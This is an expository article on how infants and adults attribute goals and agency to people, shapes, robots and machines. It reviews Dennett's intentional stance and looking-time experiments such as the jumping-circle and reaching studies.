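# How People Judge What Counts as an Agent, from Infancy to Chatbots

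## What are people judging when they treat something as an agent?

An agent, in the broad sense that psychologists and philosophers share, is something that acts to achieve goals. People treat one another and most animals as agents without thinking about it, and treat stones and teacups as mere objects. Insects, puppets, robots and chatbots are less clear cases, about which people disagree and are sometimes inconsistent. Psychologists have studied this judgement in infants and adults for decades. In an early landmark study in 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short film of moving geometric shapes. Theriault and Young recount in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology* that most viewers saw a large triangle bullying a small one.

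It is less clear what such viewers are judging. Owners disagree, for example, about whether a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a wall, backs out and heads off in a new direction is an agent. *Perspectives on agency* (Takayama, 2011) reports that one owner hesitated to send "Spot" away for maintenance because the company might return a different machine, while others worried that theirs could choke on household clutter. But in one study it cites, seven of fourteen owners of Roomba robot vacuums formed no social relationship with them, and in another, 572 of 760 messages contained no description of intimacy towards Roombas.

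Those counts measure fondness, though, and an owner who would never name an appliance may still say that it is trying to get out from under the sofa. Asking whether the machine is an agent can mean asking whether it looks alive as it backs away from the wall, whether it is trying to leave the corner, how much it can plan, or whether the owner, after some thought, would say that it really has aims of its own. Takayama attributes much of the confusion in this field to a failure to separate that last, reflective question from how things seem in the moment. Her example is Jon, who helped write the code for a robot that delivers beer. He knows how the robot works, but taking the bottle from it can still feel like dealing with a waiter.

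### Three measures

Researchers get at these questions with different instruments, and a result from one does not automatically carry over to another.

*Goal attribution* is interpreting a behaviour as directed at an outcome, as when someone says the vacuum reversed to get out of the corner. Adults reveal it when they describe, explain or predict what something does. Infants cannot report their interpretations, so experimenters compare how long they look when an action continues in a way that fits the supposed goal and when it does not. People can attribute a goal to a machine without deciding whether it believes or wants anything.

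Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, gave 90 university students a questionnaire with pictures and short descriptions of eight behaviours in a kitchen, such as mopping the floor or burning a cake. Of these students, 47 saw a person perform the behaviours and 43 saw a humanoid robot. All the students rated how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible various explanations of it were. Ratings of intentionality were similar for the robot and the human, but ratings of how well goals and lasting dispositions explained the behaviour differed systematically. The wording may account for part of the similarity, since one description, "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner", implies intent whether Ellis is a human or a robot.

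*Perceived animacy* is the impression, often immediate, that a moving thing is alive or moves itself on purpose. A dot on a screen can give this impression, though a potted fern, which is biologically alive, does not. Experimenters ask viewers to rate how alive a display looks, or infer the impression from how viewers perform on a visual task. Philosophers disagree about whether the impression is part of seeing or a quick conclusion from what one sees. Westfall argues in *Perceiving Agency* that it is perceptual, and that people perceive agents and their behaviour.

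*Rated agency* is the score that people in surveys give an entity for capacities such as planning and self-control. These surveys often collect a second score, *rated experience*, for capacities such as feeling pain, pleasure or hunger. The two scores can differ for the same entity. In the survey work that Theriault and Young review, people judge that a robot has complex goals but little capacity for pain, and that a baby has sensations but little capacity to form and carry out intentions.

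The measures influence one another. Theriault and Young describe an experiment by Adam Waytz and colleagues, who showed people videos of robots doing tasks such as clearing dishes from a table. Each video paused and showed two possible continuations, such as the robot putting the dishes in the drawers or on the counter. Some participants earned a bonus for predicting correctly, while the others just read the two options and watched. Afterwards, the predictors gave the robots higher ratings for having a mind of their own, consciousness, intentions, desires and emotions. So trying to predict something can lead people to rate its mental capacities more highly. But these ratings combine capacities for acting with capacities for feeling, so an overall increase does not show whether rated agency in particular rose.

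### Two other uses of the word

Moral agency means being answerable for right and wrong. People can attribute goals to something without blaming it for what it does. A wolf that stalks a deer is pursuing a goal, but nobody holds it morally responsible. Surveys show a less clear separation. Theriault and Young report that people tend to link rated agency with moral responsibility, and rated experience with moral rights. They add that a player who got bored with a chess computer could turn it into a toaster with a clear conscience, no matter how many intentions he had attributed to it during the game.

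Psychologists also speak of a "sense of agency", the feeling of controlling one's own movements, which can extend to tools. Takayama describes an expert surgeon who experiences a remotely operated surgical robot as part of himself while he works. She places this feeling on the same axis as the perception of agency in others, with another person at the top, an inert tool in the middle and one's own foot at the bottom. That may be useful for designing robots, which is her purpose, but it combines two different reasons for a low score. The foot scores low because it belongs to the observer, and the tool because it has no aims. Only the second reason is relevant to what people count as an agent.

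### Dennett's three stances

Much of the vocabulary in this research comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asks how a person playing chess against a computer could predict its next move.

One way to predict the machine's move is to trace its electrical state through the laws of physics. This approach, the *physical stance*, would work in principle but is hopeless for a whole game. People use it mostly for breakdowns ("nothing will happen, it isn't plugged in"). A player who knows the program can instead take the *design stance* and follow its instructions to work out its move in a given position. This ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that every part works as intended. Dennett thought that the best programs of his day were already too complex for their own designers to predict in this way.

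The player's only remaining option is to ask which move would be best. He supposes that the computer has goals (checkmate, winning pieces), constraints (the rules) and information about the board, perhaps including the player's fondness for exchanging knights for bishops. He then works out the most rational move given all that and expects the computer to make it. This is the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a thing will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it will act sensibly on them.

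The design stance fails when something breaks, and the intentional stance fails when the design is poor, since it assumes a good one. Theriault and Young illustrate this with Garry Kasparov's 1997 contest against IBM's Deep Blue, as the statistician Nate Silver tells it. Kasparov had beaten the machine earlier by taking the design stance. He knew that it relied on an archive of past games, so he opened with rare moves. In the first game of 1997, Deep Blue made a suicidal rook move that he couldn't explain from what he knew of how it worked. He apparently began to look for a purpose behind the move, and soon accused IBM of letting a grandmaster intervene. The move was the result of a bug, in which the program failed to settle on a move and picked one at random.

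The player can predict the computer's move this way without thinking that the computer has a mind. Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Calling these "information-store and goal-specifications" instead changes neither the calculation nor the predicted move. Thellman and colleagues give the example of a cartoon in which Donald Duck chases the chipmunks who are after his pancakes. Anyone watching understands that he is angry, without believing that he exists.

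Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, challenges the idea that people can attribute mental states to a robot without any commitment to those states being real. He argues that attributing a mental state consists in holding beliefs about the robot, rather than in saying something or reacting in a particular way, since people can attribute beliefs silently and without any particular reaction. If so, it is unclear how anyone could attribute a mental state with no commitment at all to its reality. But he allows that people can accept a premise for the sake of argument without believing it, and a chess player can likewise postulate desires in a chess-playing machine just to predict its moves. That seems enough to preserve Dennett's point when people attribute mental states deliberately. Whether ordinary people are doing anything so deliberate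 when they say that the vacuum "wants" to get out is an empirical question that their choice of words alone can't settle.

If the stance is so easy to take, it might fit everything, a worry Dennett (1981) himself raises in *True Believers*. He supposes that the lectern at which he is speaking believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, which is what it does. Dennett replies that the ascription gives the audience no new predictive power, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit. A thermostat is harder to exclude. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter "unity condition", under which talk of wants is justified when it unites cases that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many different ways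 in response to many different sensory inputs, and "it wants food" covers just those cases, while no single chemical or physiological explanation does. One simple mechanism explains every occasion on which a thermostat closes its switch, so by this test talk of what it wants adds nothing.

By 1981 Dennett was also making a bolder claim about what minds are. He held that anyone can adopt the intentional stance towards anything, but that how well it works is an objective fact, and that a system it predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense. This is easy to confuse with the modest claim that people use the stance and can use it on things they take to be mindless. Studies of how people treat robots depend only on the modest claim.

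### Four things that a "degree of agency" can mean

Suppose that someone gives the robot vacuum 3 out of 7 for agency. The number could express at least four different thoughts.

People may be judging how much of a capacity a machine has. A robot vacuum that maps the room and plans its route before it starts can do more than one that wanders until it hits something. Dennett's thermostat example shows how widely capacities can vary. He credits the basic model with about half a dozen beliefs at most, then imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Having more of a capacity need not make something more fully an agent. A grandmaster plans further ahead than a beginner, but both are fully agents.

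The judgement could reflect *how confident the observer is* that something is an agent. For example, a dark shape moving at the end of the garden might be a fox or a plastic bag in the wind. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely is unsure whether the shape is an agent, rather than believing that it is half an agent, and could find out by shining a torch on it.

The score could instead reflect *typicality*, which is how good an example of a category something is. Robins are more typical birds than ostriches, but ostriches are clearly still birds. Similarly, a spider might strike people as a poor example of an agent and still be one.

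The remaining possibility is *graded membership*, belonging to a category only to a degree. People who know everything about carpets can still find no clear answer to whether a carpet is furniture. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, calls a concept vague when its category has no clearly defined boundary. "Tall" is a standard example.

Confidence and graded membership are the easiest pair to mix up, because both can be expressed as a number between 0 and 1. *Relationship of fuzzy classifiers to statistical classifiers and neural classifiers* retells an example of the difference from James Bezdek, who worked on the mathematics of partial membership. A person dying of thirst in the desert finds two bottles. The contents of the first are labeled as having a 0.9 *membership* in the class of non-poisonous drinks, and those of the second as having a 0.9 *probability*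 of belonging to it. The first bottle holds something close to good drinking water, perhaps a bit murky. The second has a 90% chance of holding a perfectly good drink and a 10% chance of holding one that may kill. Testing the contents would change the probability to 0 or 1 but leave the membership at 0.9.

Hampton argues that typicality and membership both arise from similarity to a prototype, the mental summary of what members of a category are usually like. If he is right, the two will often rise and fall together in the data even though they mean different things, which is another reason they are hard to tell apart.

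Most rating scales record only the number, which affects how the evidence should be read. In *Natural categories* (1978), McCloskey and Glucksberg asked thirty students to sort items into categories on two occasions. The students disagreed with one another about intermediate cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, and often reversed their own verdicts. The researchers took this to show that the categories have no clear boundaries, but people who were unsure where a sharp boundary lay might have wavered in much the same way.

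## How do infants work out that something is pursuing a goal?

Almost all the evidence about how infants attribute goals in their first year comes from how long they look at things, and much of the debate is about what a long look means.

### What looking times measure

Babies look at a short scene for less and less time as it is repeated. Psychologists call this decline *habituation* and use it to familiarize infants with a scene before testing them. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) repeated a scene until an infant's looking on three trials in a row fell to half its starting level or less, or until the infant had seen it 12 or 14 times. Each trial ended when the infant had looked away for two seconds or a time limit ran out. The experimenter timing the looks could see the baby's face but not the scene, and so could not bias the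 result.

The infant then sees two new scenes in alternation. The *violation-of-expectation* method relies on the assumption that infants look longer at the scene they did not expect. That assumption is unreliable by itself, because infants can also look longer at a scene that has more movement or looks different from what came before. A good experiment therefore makes the expected scene look more different from the introduction than the unexpected scene does. It also includes a control group, which sees the same two test scenes after a different introduction. If the control group has no preference, neither test scene is simply more interesting.

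### The circle that jumped

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) used this method in the experiment that most later work starts from. Twelve-month-olds watched a computer animation of a small circle and a large circle with a rectangle between them. The small circle repeatedly jumped over the rectangle and touched the large one. Neither circle had a face or limbs. According to Gergely, in *What should a robot learn from an infant*, adults watching the animation described the jump immediately as a sensible way to reach the large circle.

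A control group saw the same circles, rectangle and jump, but the rectangle stood behind the small circle, where it didn't block the way, and the circle jumped over empty space.

For the test, the experimenters removed the rectangle and showed each infant two scenes in random order. In one, the small circle made its familiar jump, though there was no longer anything to jump over. In the other, it went straight to the large circle, which none of the infants had seen it do before.

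The infants who had seen the rectangle in the way looked significantly longer at the old jump, and the straight path did not revive their interest. If they had only been tracking how the circle moved, they should have found the straight path more novel and looked at it longer. The control group looked equally long at both scenes. So the jump surprised the first group because they had previously seen it serve a purpose, not because it was more interesting in itself.

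Gergely's group later found the same pattern at nine months. They also showed the animation to six-month-olds, but Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, claims the effect only for the two older ages.

*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* reports a more recent experiment, in which 24 twelve-month-olds watched a figure that could now reach its object directly. The infants looked longer when it took an unnecessary detour, for 17.32 seconds on average, and the data favoured the predicted difference over no difference by a factor of about 324. The standard deviation was 16.54 seconds, nearly as large as the average, so individual infants varied widely and the result describes the group far better than any one of them.

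### Action, goal and situation

Gergely and Csibra explain these results by proposing that infants take a *teleological stance*, which means they explain an action by the goal it efficiently achieves in the given situation. The stance relates the figure's action, its outcome, and the features of the surroundings that limit what the figure could have done. Infants treat the outcome as the goal only if the action is an efficient way to reach it in those surroundings. This requirement is the *efficiency principle*, which Gergely calls the "principle of rational action". It is the expectation that an agent will take the available route to its goal that requires the least effort. Csibra describes the stance as a bias in how infants interpret events, so they don't have to reason through the steps.

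Only the jump over the rectangle meets the requirement. This explains why the control group, which saw the circle jump over empty space, had no preference at the test. Those infants had no goal to attribute to the circle, so they had no basis for predicting its next move.

If the three elements have to fit together in this way, an infant who knows two of them should be able to work out the third. In Csibra's everyday example, someone who sees a person drilling a corkscrew into a bottle to get at the wine will assume there is a cork in the neck, even if they can't see it, because otherwise the drilling would be pointless.

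In the 1995 experiment, the infants knew the goal and the situation and had to infer the action. *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* (Csibra, Biro and colleagues, 2003) tested whether infants could also infer the goal from the action and the situation, and the situation from the action and the goal.

To test whether infants could infer an unseen goal, experimenters showed them a large ball following a small one. The small ball went through a gap between two barriers, but the large ball was too big for the gap and went around. Both then left the screen, so the infants never saw the chase end. The experimenters then widened the gap for one group of twelve-month-olds. These infants looked longer when the large ball still took the detour than when it went through the gap. For another group, the experimenters revealed the area where the balls had gone,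 and the small ball stopped there. These infants looked longer when the large ball went past the small one than when it stopped beside it. Both differences were significant at the 5% level.

In the test of the unseen situation, a ball jumped on its way to another ball, while a screen hid the area under the jump. When the screen was removed, twelve-month-olds looked longer if there was nothing behind it than if there was an obstacle (p < 0.01). No law of physics requires an obstacle there, so the only reason to expect one was that the ball had jumped.

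Nine-month-olds failed both of these tasks, although they had succeeded with the jumping circle. They could apparently use a goal they had seen to predict a new action some months before they could infer a goal or an obstacle they had not seen. This makes it less likely that the three inferences develop together, although the scheme might suggest that they do. Infants may also need more than the scheme to interpret a failed action. Csibra cites work by Andrew Meltzoff in which 18-month-olds watched an adult fail at a task and then completed it themselves, while 12-month-olds in a later study did not. Csibra suggests that the younger infants may have struggled to disregard the outcome they had seen.

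A simpler possible explanation for the chase result is that a ball going past another one is more interesting to watch than a ball stopping. Wagner and Carey, in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, therefore repeated the test with 20 twelve-month-olds, controlling for the total amount of motion and adding a condition without an initial chase. Csibra reports that they replicated the finding.

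Knowing two of the elements is rarely enough to determine the third exactly. A jump over a hidden space would make sense if the space contained a wall, a hole or a puddle. The infants' looking shows that they expected something there to justify the jump, but not how specific their expectation was.

### Hands, toys and a moving box

Most of the agents babies meet are people, and a separate line of research began by testing how infants understand a person's reach. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left instead of a ball on the right. Once the infants had habituated, meaning they looked at the reach for less time, she swapped the toys. The hand then reached either to the same place for the other toy or to the new place for the original toy. Infants of 6 and 9 months looked longer when the hand took the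 other toy, even though its path was familiar. They had apparently understood that the original toy was the goal of the reach.

Csibra points out that this result doesn't show that infants think the hand moved *in order to* get the bear, since they could just associate the hand with the bear. He finds better evidence in a study by Woodward and Jessica Sommerville, in which 12-month-olds saw two transparent boxes, each with a different toy inside. A hand touched a box, opened it and took out the toy. After the toys had changed places, infants looked longer if the hand went to the same box as before, which now held the other toy. In a control condition, the hand also touched a box and grasped a toy, but the toys sat in front of the boxes, so touching a box did not help to get one. Infants in this condition did not expect the hand to follow the toy.

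If infants learn about goals from watching people, they might at first attribute goals only to people and things that resemble them. An earlier study suggested this was true at six and a half months, when infants attributed goals to a human and a humanoid robot. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, Csibra (2008) showed infants of the same age a box that slightly varied its route to the goal while keeping to efficient routes, and they attributed a goal to it. Infants of that age therefore don't need to see something humanlike to attribute a goal, although they may need slightly more information from the movement of a box than from that of a person.

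### Does the action have to be efficient?

In *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal* (1997), David and Ann Premack accept the 1995 results but reject the explanation that infants rely on rationality to attribute goals. They argue that infants attribute goals to things that move consistently towards a target, and expect such things to adjust when circumstances change. For example, the pursuer should turn right if the target moves to the right, and stop jumping if a barrier disappears.

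They also ask what the efficiency principle implies about agents that are a little silly. A ball might jump higher than it needs to or turn two somersaults on its way over a barrier. A man might clean his glasses while he walks and not look where he is going. Both still seem to be heading somewhere. If infants attributed goals only to rational agents, they could never see anything as pursuing a goal irrationally.

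The objection works against a strict version of the principle, since a agent can have a goal and still waste some motion. But the Premacks' own account has trouble explaining the control group's results. The circle those infants saw moved towards the same target every time, which on that account should have been enough for them to attribute a goal to it, yet they seemed not to. The Premacks say that the reason is an empirical question and that no theory predicts which paths will lead an infant to attribute a goal, but the efficiency principle does predict this, at least in this case.

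Later evidence also suggests that efficiency plays some role. The review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes a study in which infants of 6 to 8 months saw an arm reach an object either by moving other objects aside unnecessarily or by snaking around an obstacle in a way no real arm could. The infants looked longer at the unnecessary action than at the impossible one. The review also cites several studies suggesting that an inefficient action can stop infants of 7 to 12 months from attributing a goal at all.

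One popular piece of supporting evidence, from imitation, has not held up as well. Most 14-month-olds who see an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead will later use their own foreheads. Gergely and two colleagues found that only a minority did so if the adult had been holding a blanket around herself with both hands. They concluded that infants copy the odd action only when the adult had no good reason for it. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket had simply distracted the infants. When they changed how eye-catching the surroundings were in the two conditions, the results were the opposite of what the rational account predicts. This weakens the evidence from imitation but does not affect the looking-time experiments, which don't require infants to copy anything.

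### Goals with or without minds

Gergely and colleagues named their 1995 paper after Dennett's intentional stance and claimed that one-year-olds could take it, which would mean attributing beliefs and desires to a circle. Within a few years, two of them had adopted a more modest position. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) propose that infants start with explanations that don't refer to mental states. Their example is the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only the road and the outcome, while "it wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken.

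Csibra and Gergely argue mainly from simplicity. The infant can see the barrier and the large circle, and needs nothing else to predict that the small circle will take a straight path once the barrier has gone. Adding that the small circle believes the way is clear and wants to reach the large one makes the explanation more complex but gives the same prediction. Mental states become useful for explaining behaviour when they don't match the facts, as when someone looks for a toy in the wrong place because she did not see it move. Csibra and Gergely compare this with the introduction of imaginary numbers, which mathematicians needed so that every real number would have a square root. In the same way, children would invent beliefs so that they can go on explaining behaviour as efficient when it does not fit the real situation.

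People usually identify a desire by asking which outcome would justify the behaviour. This is a difficulty for the possibility that infants first attribute desires and only later learn to talk about outcomes alone, because they would already need this teleological reasoning to attribute the desires.

"To get to the other side" might also just be shorthand for a desire. Csibra and Gergely concede that their experiments cannot exclude this. Autistic children often have difficulty with tests of understanding other people's beliefs, so they predicted that these children would also have difficulty attributing goals if both depend on the same ability. By 2003 Csibra could cite studies in which autistic people attributed goals to animated shapes in the same way as typical children. This supports a separation between goals and beliefs, but it is weaker evidence for a separation between goals and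 desires, since a child might misunderstand false beliefs and still understand wanting well.

The rival view, held by Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016), is that humans are born with a system for psychological reasoning, which lets infants infer the mental states behind an agent's actions. This view also includes a principle of rationality, so the jumping circle fits it just as well.

The best evidence that infants consider what an agent can see comes from cases in which the agent lacks information that the infant has. Woo and colleagues describe a study of 6-month-olds by Yuyan Luo and Susan Johnson, in which a person reached for one object without having seen that there was a second. When she could later see both, the infants did not expect her to keep choosing the first. The infants could see both objects even when she could not, so their expectations seem to have depended on what she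 could see.

Agents with false beliefs give infants a harder test. In an experiment from *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, infants watched rabbits open boxes to look for a toy that had moved from one box to another. When the rabbits knew where the toy was, infants spent 58.2% of their looking time on the rabbit that opened the new box. When the rabbits falsely believed the toy was still in the original box, infants spent 57.0% on the rabbit that opened the original box. Both figures are only a little above the chance level of 50%, but the reversal was significant (p < 0.001). Infants who considered only the toy's real location would have had no reason to favor different rabbits in the two cases.

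A defender of non-mental teleology can reply that infants treat what an agent has seen as one more feature of its situation, like a wall. The infant then expects the agent to take the most sensible route given the information it has had, and need not imagine any inner state that causes the behaviour. But this makes the account much less simple than it was, because an infant who tracks what each rabbit has seen, and uses that to predict where it will search, is already doing much of what attributing a belief is supposed to do. It is still disputed whether the infant represents this information as something inside the rabbit, and looking times are poorly suited to settling that.

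The evidence also does not show that infants think about minds whenever they attribute a goal. If infants in Woodward's task rely on the person's preference between two toys, they should need to see her choose. Hernik and Southgate tested this in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* with a single object and no choice. One group of infants saw an agent go around a wall to reach the object, and the other saw it take the same path with no wall. The researchers predicted that the efficient detour alone would lead infants to attribute a goal to the agent and expect it to keep that goal when a second object appeared. They conclude that nine-month-olds can reason about an agent's goals without knowing its preferences.

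### Learning from one's own hands

Neither of those accounts explains why infants first succeed at Woodward's task when they do. Babies begin reaching for and picking up objects at about 4 to 5 months and manipulate them from about 6 to 8 months, according to Liu and colleagues (2019). At three months, infants in Woodward's task look equally at both test events, but at about six months they begin to understand that someone else is reaching for a particular toy. This timing suggests that infants learn what reaching is for by doing it.

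Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham tested the idea by giving three-month-olds "sticky mittens" covered in Velcro, which toys would cling to. After a session of picking up toys with the mittens, the infants did expect another person to reach for the same toy. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (Király, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2003) describes a related "narrow scope" view, that infants of 6 and 9 months attribute goals only to highly familiar actions such as grasping.

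Trained infants show the mittens effect only when the person wears similar mittens and reaches for the same objects the infants handled. The theory behind the effect also has an old problem. If babies get only sensation from their own movements, it is unclear how they come to understand even their own goals.

The jumping circle is difficult for this account too, since nine-month-olds have never jumped over a barrier. Liu and colleagues extended the challenge to three-month-olds, who are too young to reach for objects. As Woo and colleagues recount, the infants watched a person reach over a barrier to touch a ball, which changed colour and made a sound when she touched it. Once the barrier was gone, the infants expected her to reach directly. They did not expect this if her hand had stopped short of the ball and the ball had lit up by itself. This suggests another explanation for the mittens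 effect. Perhaps wearing the mittens taught infants that touching a toy does something to it, which was what they had needed to learn.

Measurements of pupil size also provide some support. Gredebäck and Melinder (2011), in *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants*, showed infants people being fed in sensible and senseless ways. The infants' pupils widened at the senseless feeding, but only when the scene included plenty of context.

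Woo and colleagues then asked how three-month-olds interpret Woodward's task. They noticed that the original habituation scene is ambiguous. A person who always reaches for a bear on the left may want the bear, or may want whatever is on the left. Older infants may expect people to reach for particular objects, while younger ones may have no such expectation. If so, younger infants could reasonably look equally at both test events because the evidence is ambiguous, and clearer evidence should change how they look. The team ran five experiments. The actor reached in the first four, and in the last he let his arm fall limply with his head turned away.

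| What infants saw first | Infants | Mean looking, different object | Mean looking, different place | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one object in one place | 20 | 22.00 s | 22.02 s | 0.875 |
| Reaches for one object in two places | 24 | 13.21 s | 9.52 s | 0.007 |
| Reaches to one place for two objects | 24 | 7.33 s | 13.23 s | 0.003 |
| Reaches to one place for two objects, with a new path at test | 24 | 9.25 s | 14.99 s | 0.036 |
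| A limp hand falling on one object in two places | 24 | 11.43 s | 11.60 s | 0.870 |

When an actor kept reaching for the same object as it changed places, infants looked longer if he then reached for a different object. When he kept reaching to the same place, they looked longer if he then reached somewhere else, and this held even when the path of his hand was new. They learned either goal within 14 reaches, at an age when they could not yet reach for anything themselves.

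The results are a little less clear-cut than they look in the table. The team ran the first experiment in a laboratory and the others over video calls during the pandemic, with a different actor and different toys. The argument about ambiguity depends partly on the contrast between the first two experiments, which only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The fourth experiment strengthens that argument, because the actor used both hands at test, as in the first, and the infants still formed an expectation.

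This is strong evidence against the claim that infants must reach before they can see others' reaching as purposeful. A weaker claim, that reaching helps infants understand others' reaching, could still be true. Woo and colleagues think children probably have to learn that reaching is typically directed at objects, and practice with their own hands is one obvious way to learn it. Three-month-olds have also spent many hours watching adults pick things up, so the experiments do not show that infants have the idea of a goal before any experience.

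The limp hand checked whether infants were merely noticing which toy lit up when something touched it. They formed no expectation after seeing the limp hand, which ruled out this explanation. But the limp hand differed from a real reach in several ways, because the actor looked away, the arm fell under its own weight, and the back of the hand touched the toy. Any one of these differences might have been enough to stop three-month-olds from attributing a goal.

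## Which cues make infants treat an object as an agent, and how firm is the evidence?

Six-month-olds attributed a goal to a plain box, and three-month-olds attributed none to a person's limp hand, so human appearance can't be the only cue. Psychologists disagree about whether infants must recognise something as an agent before they look for a goal in what it does.

On the *cue-first* account, infants use a visible sign to identify something as a person or an agent, and only then ask what it is trying to achieve. Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007) describe two versions of this account in *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*. In the version associated with Meltzoff and Woodward, the sign is something human, such as a face or a grasping hand. In the version associated with David Premack and the psychologist Alan Leslie, the sign is *self-propulsion*,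 or movement that starts or changes without an outside push.

Biro and colleagues defend an *efficiency* account, in which infants can apply the efficiency principle to anything that moves, even without a sign of agency such as a face or self-started movement. On this account, infants learn only gradually that faces, self-started movement and the pursuit of goals usually occur together. After that, a face or a self-started movement can serve as a shortcut.

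The two accounts often make the same predictions, because most things that pursue goals also move by themselves. Researchers can distinguish the accounts using unusual cases, such as a ball that needs a knock to start moving but then takes a sensible route to a target.

### Self-started movement

Self-started movement attracts babies almost from birth. Elisa Di Giorgio and colleagues reported in 2017 that newborns looked longer at an object that began moving by itself than at one that began moving when another object touched it. The preference disappeared when the displays no longer showed how the movement began, although the newborns could still tell the displays apart. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review, attributes this early orienting to a rudimentary system below the cortex that develops further over the next few years. The preference is at most a precursor to perceiving animacy,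 because newborns might prefer one kind of motion without taking either object to be alive. The experiment also did not test whether they attributed a goal to either object.

By five months, self-propulsion also changes what infants expect an object to do. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which infants saw a box move by itself. They showed no surprise when it then reversed direction, stayed still after something hit it or hung in mid-air when released. The same events surprised infants who had only seen a hand push the box. The first group seem to have credited the box with an internal source of power, but this doesn't mean they gave it a goal, since a car engine also has internal power.

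In *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, Luo and Baillargeon (2005) tested directly whether five-month-olds attribute a goal to a box. The box had no face, moved rigidly and did not respond to anyone. The infants first watched it start moving in plain view and reverse direction several times. It then approached one of two objects and rested against it. After the objects had swapped places, the infants looked longer when the box approached the other object than when it approached the original one in its new position. At the time, five months was also the youngest age at which researchers had found infants attributing goals to people, so the result counts against the idea that infants first learn about goals from people and later extend that understanding to other things.

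It is less clear whether self-propulsion made the difference. Woodward had found no such effect in six- and nine-month-olds when a rod or a mechanical claw approached a toy. Infants saw the box start moving on its own but did not see the rod or claw do so. However, the studies also differed in other ways.

### Responding, varying and looking human

Another possible cue is *contingent responding*, which means reacting in step with what someone else does. Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey tested it in 1998 with unfamiliar objects. Each object either had a face or didn't, and it beeped and flashed either in response to the infant's own sounds and movements or regardless of them. The object then turned to one side. Twelve-month-olds followed its turn, as they would follow a person's gaze, only if it had a face or had responded to them. *The Representation of Agents in Auditory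 Verbal Hallucinations* cites the experiment as evidence that infants attribute agency early in life.

Either cue was enough on its own, so neither was necessary. The infants followed the object's turn as though it could look at something, but that is a different response from expecting an action to have a particular goal. The experiment doesn't show what else they attributed to the object.

The effect of contingent responding also seems to depend on the setting. In Beier and Carey (2013), *Contingency Is Not Enough*, infants of 12 to 13 months watched an object respond to an experimenter rather than to them. The object's responses alone were not enough for the infants to treat it as an agent. How the experimenter behaved towards it also mattered, and the same was true of adults.

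A third cue is whether an object reaches the same goal in different ways. A stick that arrives from several directions is more plausibly aiming at something than one that always slides along the same track, which might be part of a machine. Biro and colleagues report that Biro and Leslie (2007) moved a wooden rod towards one of two toys, adding cues to see how many each age group needed. The older infants attributed a goal to the rod when it moved by itself and had an obvious effect on the toy. The youngest, at about six months, did so only if the rod also varied its approach.

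Variation in an object's path may also explain why six-and-a-half-month-olds at first seemed to attribute goals only to people and humanlike robots, in a 2005 study by Kamewari and colleagues. The box in that study went around an obstacle the same way every time, and infants attributed no goal to it. In Csibra's later experiment, the box went sometimes to the left of the obstacle and sometimes to the right, and infants did attribute a goal to it. Infants had attributed a goal to the robot without such variation, so its humanlike body may have made up for the lack of it.

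At later ages, infants respond to more than a humanlike body. Andrew Meltzoff and colleagues reported in 2010 that 18-month-olds were more likely to follow a robot's gaze if they had first watched it interact socially with an adult than if they had seen the same robot without that interaction. As in Beier and Carey's experiments, infants took account of how a person treated the unfamiliar object.

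Infants may also use other cues. Tanja Hofer and colleagues found that nine-month-olds attributed a goal to a mechanical claw when they could see a person's hand holding it. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* tested whether good or bad outcomes also lead six-month-olds to attribute agency, using a claw that had either helped someone open a box or shut the box on them. Infants attributed agency to the claw only when it had shut the box. This suggests that infants treat harm as a sign of agency, which neither account predicts.

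### Launching the circle from outside

These experiments show that various cues can help infants treat an object as an agent, but not whether infants need any of them. To test that, researchers had to remove the signs of self-propulsion and keep the efficient route.

*Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999) hid the start of a ball's movement. The ball flew in from off screen, cleared a column and landed beside a target. The column's height changed between trials, and the ball always flew just high enough to clear it. The experimenters then removed the column, as in the 1995 barrier experiment. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the ball still flew in an arc than when it took the new straight path. A control group saw the column hanging in the air, where it did not block the direct route. The height of the ball's flight still varied with the column's height, but these infants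 formed no expectation about its path.

A supporter of the cue-first account could reply that infants assume a moving object is self-propelled unless they see otherwise. Biro and colleagues therefore showed 42 twelve-month-olds what set the object in motion. A yellow circle rolled in and struck a small red one, which immediately flew over the column to a large blue one. In the test, the infants again looked longer at the unnecessary arc than at the straight path (p < 0.05). Biro and colleagues did not run a control group with the launched circle, so the evidence against a simple preference for arcs comes from the 1999 controls.

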